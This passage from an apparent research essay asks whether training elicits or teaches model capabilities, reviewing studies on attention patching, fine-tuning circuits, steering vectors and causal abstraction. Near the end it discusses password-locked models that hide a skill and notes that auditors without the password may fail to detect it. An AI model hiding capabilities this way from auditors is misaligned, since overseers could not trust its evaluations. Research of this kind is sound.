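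With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. The researchers tried two other ways of prompting the model. They strengthened or weakened the components for particular concepts, such as blue, in its internal representation of the prompt, or they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With either method, every run could produce the circles from about 6,000 steps. By the mechanistic criterion, training after that point mostly elicited a skill that earlier training had taught.

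An intervention on activations might itself supply the solution, but the timing is evidence against that here. If a stronger signal for blue were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should also have worked at checkpoints from well before 6,000 steps, so those checkpoints serve as controls.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. Ordinary prompts never produced women with hats, a combination missing from the training data, even after two million training steps. Interventions inside the model began to produce them after about 500,000 steps. These are simple combinations of visual features, and the result may not carry over to skills such as programming.

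### Dating a capability with patches

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes when a language model acquires a skill. The study used ten training runs for each size of Pythia model it tested, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The tasks included repeating a string and continuing a numbered list. A model's probability for the correct next token often jumped from one checkpoint to the next, at a different time in each run.

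Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. They conclude that this patching elicits the capability before it arises naturally.

If an earlier checkpoint answers correctly once a later model's attention patterns are copied into it, that is not good evidence that it already had the capability, because the later model computed those patterns on the same question. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". Before the jump in performance, the last position in one attention head gives considerable attention to "John", and afterwards it gives most of its attention to "Mary". Copying the later pattern into the earlier model directs its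 attention to the answer.

The study helps establish when the behaviour appeared, usually to within the 1,000 steps between checkpoints. It also identifies attention as the missing part, with the rest of the computation apparently already in place. But the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task, so the date may apply only to a particular question rather than to the skill. The tasks are also elementary, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

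### Tracking objects before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may improve a mechanism that already works. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly.

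The researchers identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads compute the position of the correct object in the text, others pass that position on, and the rest use it to retrieve the object's name. With all other heads disabled, this circuit scored 66% in Llama-7B, matching the full model. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored about 1%. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the old circuit, but about nine or ten points of the final score depended on other heads. A separate search for circuits in the arithmetic models found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work.

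Copying the output of the last group of heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's score to that of the fine-tuned model. Those heads carry the name of the correct object, so this patch nearly supplies the answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the object's position also produced a substantial gain. This is better evidence about Llama-7B's own capability, because Llama-7B still had to find the object at that position.

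The model used the same method before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning made the method more accurate and added parts to it. A strict choice between old and new computations therefore does not describe this case well.

### What reasoning training adds

The same question arises for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. This is the mechanistic side of the pass@*k* dispute. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can reason like its trained version if something else determines when it takes each kind of step. They compared nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

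They first used each reasoning model's activations to sort sentences from its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

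Steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% when they were trained on another model's solutions, a method called distillation. The three rows below give MATH-500 scores, all with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model.

| Reasoning training | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
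|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distillation could also be low because their method failed to find suitable vectors.

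The high figure is also open to question because a model that can solve the problem chooses the steering as the solution is being written. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5–12% of the tokens cannot convey enough information to produce the answers. But in a 500-token solution, choosing which 50 tokens to steer can carry about 230 bits, and choosing one of 15 vectors for each can carry another 195. The answer to a school arithmetic problem takes perhaps 10 or 15 bits, so steering could work partly like the hints chosen for each question in the previous section. When the researchers chose the categories at random, steering closed between 20% and 28% of the gap, down from about 77%. This drop shows that the choices matter, but not whether they convey good timing or hints about the answer.

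*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains a single steering vector for one layer. Because the vector is the same for every question, it cannot carry a hint about a particular one. For many choices of layer, it still recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, which supports the view that the base model already contains much of the necessary machinery.

Other evidence suggests that training adds new parts to a model's circuits. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after training to find attention heads that appeared only afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation added many such heads, most of which remained in the circuit during fine-tuning. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, added fewer, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward changed. This broadly agrees with Venhoff and colleagues'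 distinction.

But a head that is new to a circuit isn't necessarily performing a new computation. The circuit includes only the connections ranked most important, so a head can enter it by moving slightly up the ranking. Disabling the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30, but disabling them in the version with 7 billion parameters raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. On this evidence, the new heads were not consistently responsible for the better reasoning.

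### When two mechanisms count as the same

To decide whether a computation is new, researchers need a standard for when two mechanisms count as the same. The standard has to allow some changes in the weights, or all fine-tuning would count as teaching, but it also has to be more specific than "predicting the next token", or no fine-tuning would count.

One standard is causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the two match if they have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that corresponding changes inside them have corresponding effects. To test whether a model calculates 2 + 3 + 4 by first adding 2 and 3, a researcher can run it on 6 + 3 + 1 and copy the activations that are supposed to hold the first sum, 9, into the run on 2 + 3 + 4. If the model now answers 13, it is behaving as the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical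 Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says researchers measure partial matches by the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. One could compare a model with the same algorithm, using the same swaps, before and after training.

The result depends on how much freedom researchers have to choose which activations stand for which quantity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation between activations and quantities can match any model to any algorithm. In its experiments, such translations correctly predicted the effects of over 80% of swaps in networks with random weights. This is the waterfall problem again, because the translation performs the computation that is credited to the model. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem but could miss a mechanism that a model represents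 nonlinearly.

### Old parts in a new arrangement

A capability can also be new even when the model already had all its parts. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek R1.

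The researchers had both models read the same solutions and recorded their activations shortly before each change of approach, or backtrack. Subtracting the average activations from these gave a steering vector for each model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model reliably made it backtrack more, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

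The base model evidently represented something that the reasoning model later used to trigger backtracking, but the base model did not connect that representation to backtracking. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing. They studied one pair of models, and the direction they found is only one component of the mechanism, since the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it.

It seems better to treat the connection between existing parts as part of the computation. Otherwise the blank computer would already be able to play chess, because a chess program only rearranges instructions that the machine can execute. If the connection counts, distillation taught the model at least part of its backtracking. The experiments in which models learned to chain familiar string functions would also count as teaching, though the models already knew every function. A new arrangement can take very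 few bits to specify. Choosing three different operations from ten and putting them in order takes log2(720), or about 9.5 bits, less than the door code.

### The door code and the locked skill

Learning the door code and unlocking the programming skill can take similar amounts of training, but the models differ internally before that training. In the door code case, the model can already write digits and store associations, but nothing in it connects this door with this number. The locked model already has a computation that turns programming questions into working code.

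A researcher who knows the password could test this by measuring how it changes the activations on one set of programming questions, then adding the average change to the activations on different questions asked without the password. If the model then writes good code, the added numbers cannot have contained all the solutions. No comparable signal from the untrained model's activations would reveal the door code, except by luck. The criterion also correctly classifies removing a password lock as using an existing capability, even when removal takes thousands of bits of training, because the model already had the skill.

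An auditor without the password has a harder task because the relevant computation may not run until the password appears, so a probe could miss it.

| Case | What exists beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | The whole computation | Elicitation |
| Phone book | A way to store and recite numbers | Teaching |
| Door code | A way to store and write digits | Teaching, if the model trains on it |
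| Answer key | A way to find and copy text | Supplying, if the task is chemistry |
| Grammar book | English and a way to use descriptions | Some of each |
| Blank computer | A way to execute instructions | Supplying, if the program counts as part of the computation |

Jain and colleagues' definition would give the last verdict only with a limit on the identifier, which could otherwise be a whole chess program.

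An answer key in the prompt activates the model's existing ability to copy, so the criterion has to specify which computation solves the task. Researchers can then distinguish copying the key from solving the chemistry problems by blocking the model's attention to the key. If the model stops answering correctly, its answers were coming from the prompt. The same method could show which words of a Kalamang translation depend on dictionary entries, and whether the word order depends on the book's explanations or on its examples.
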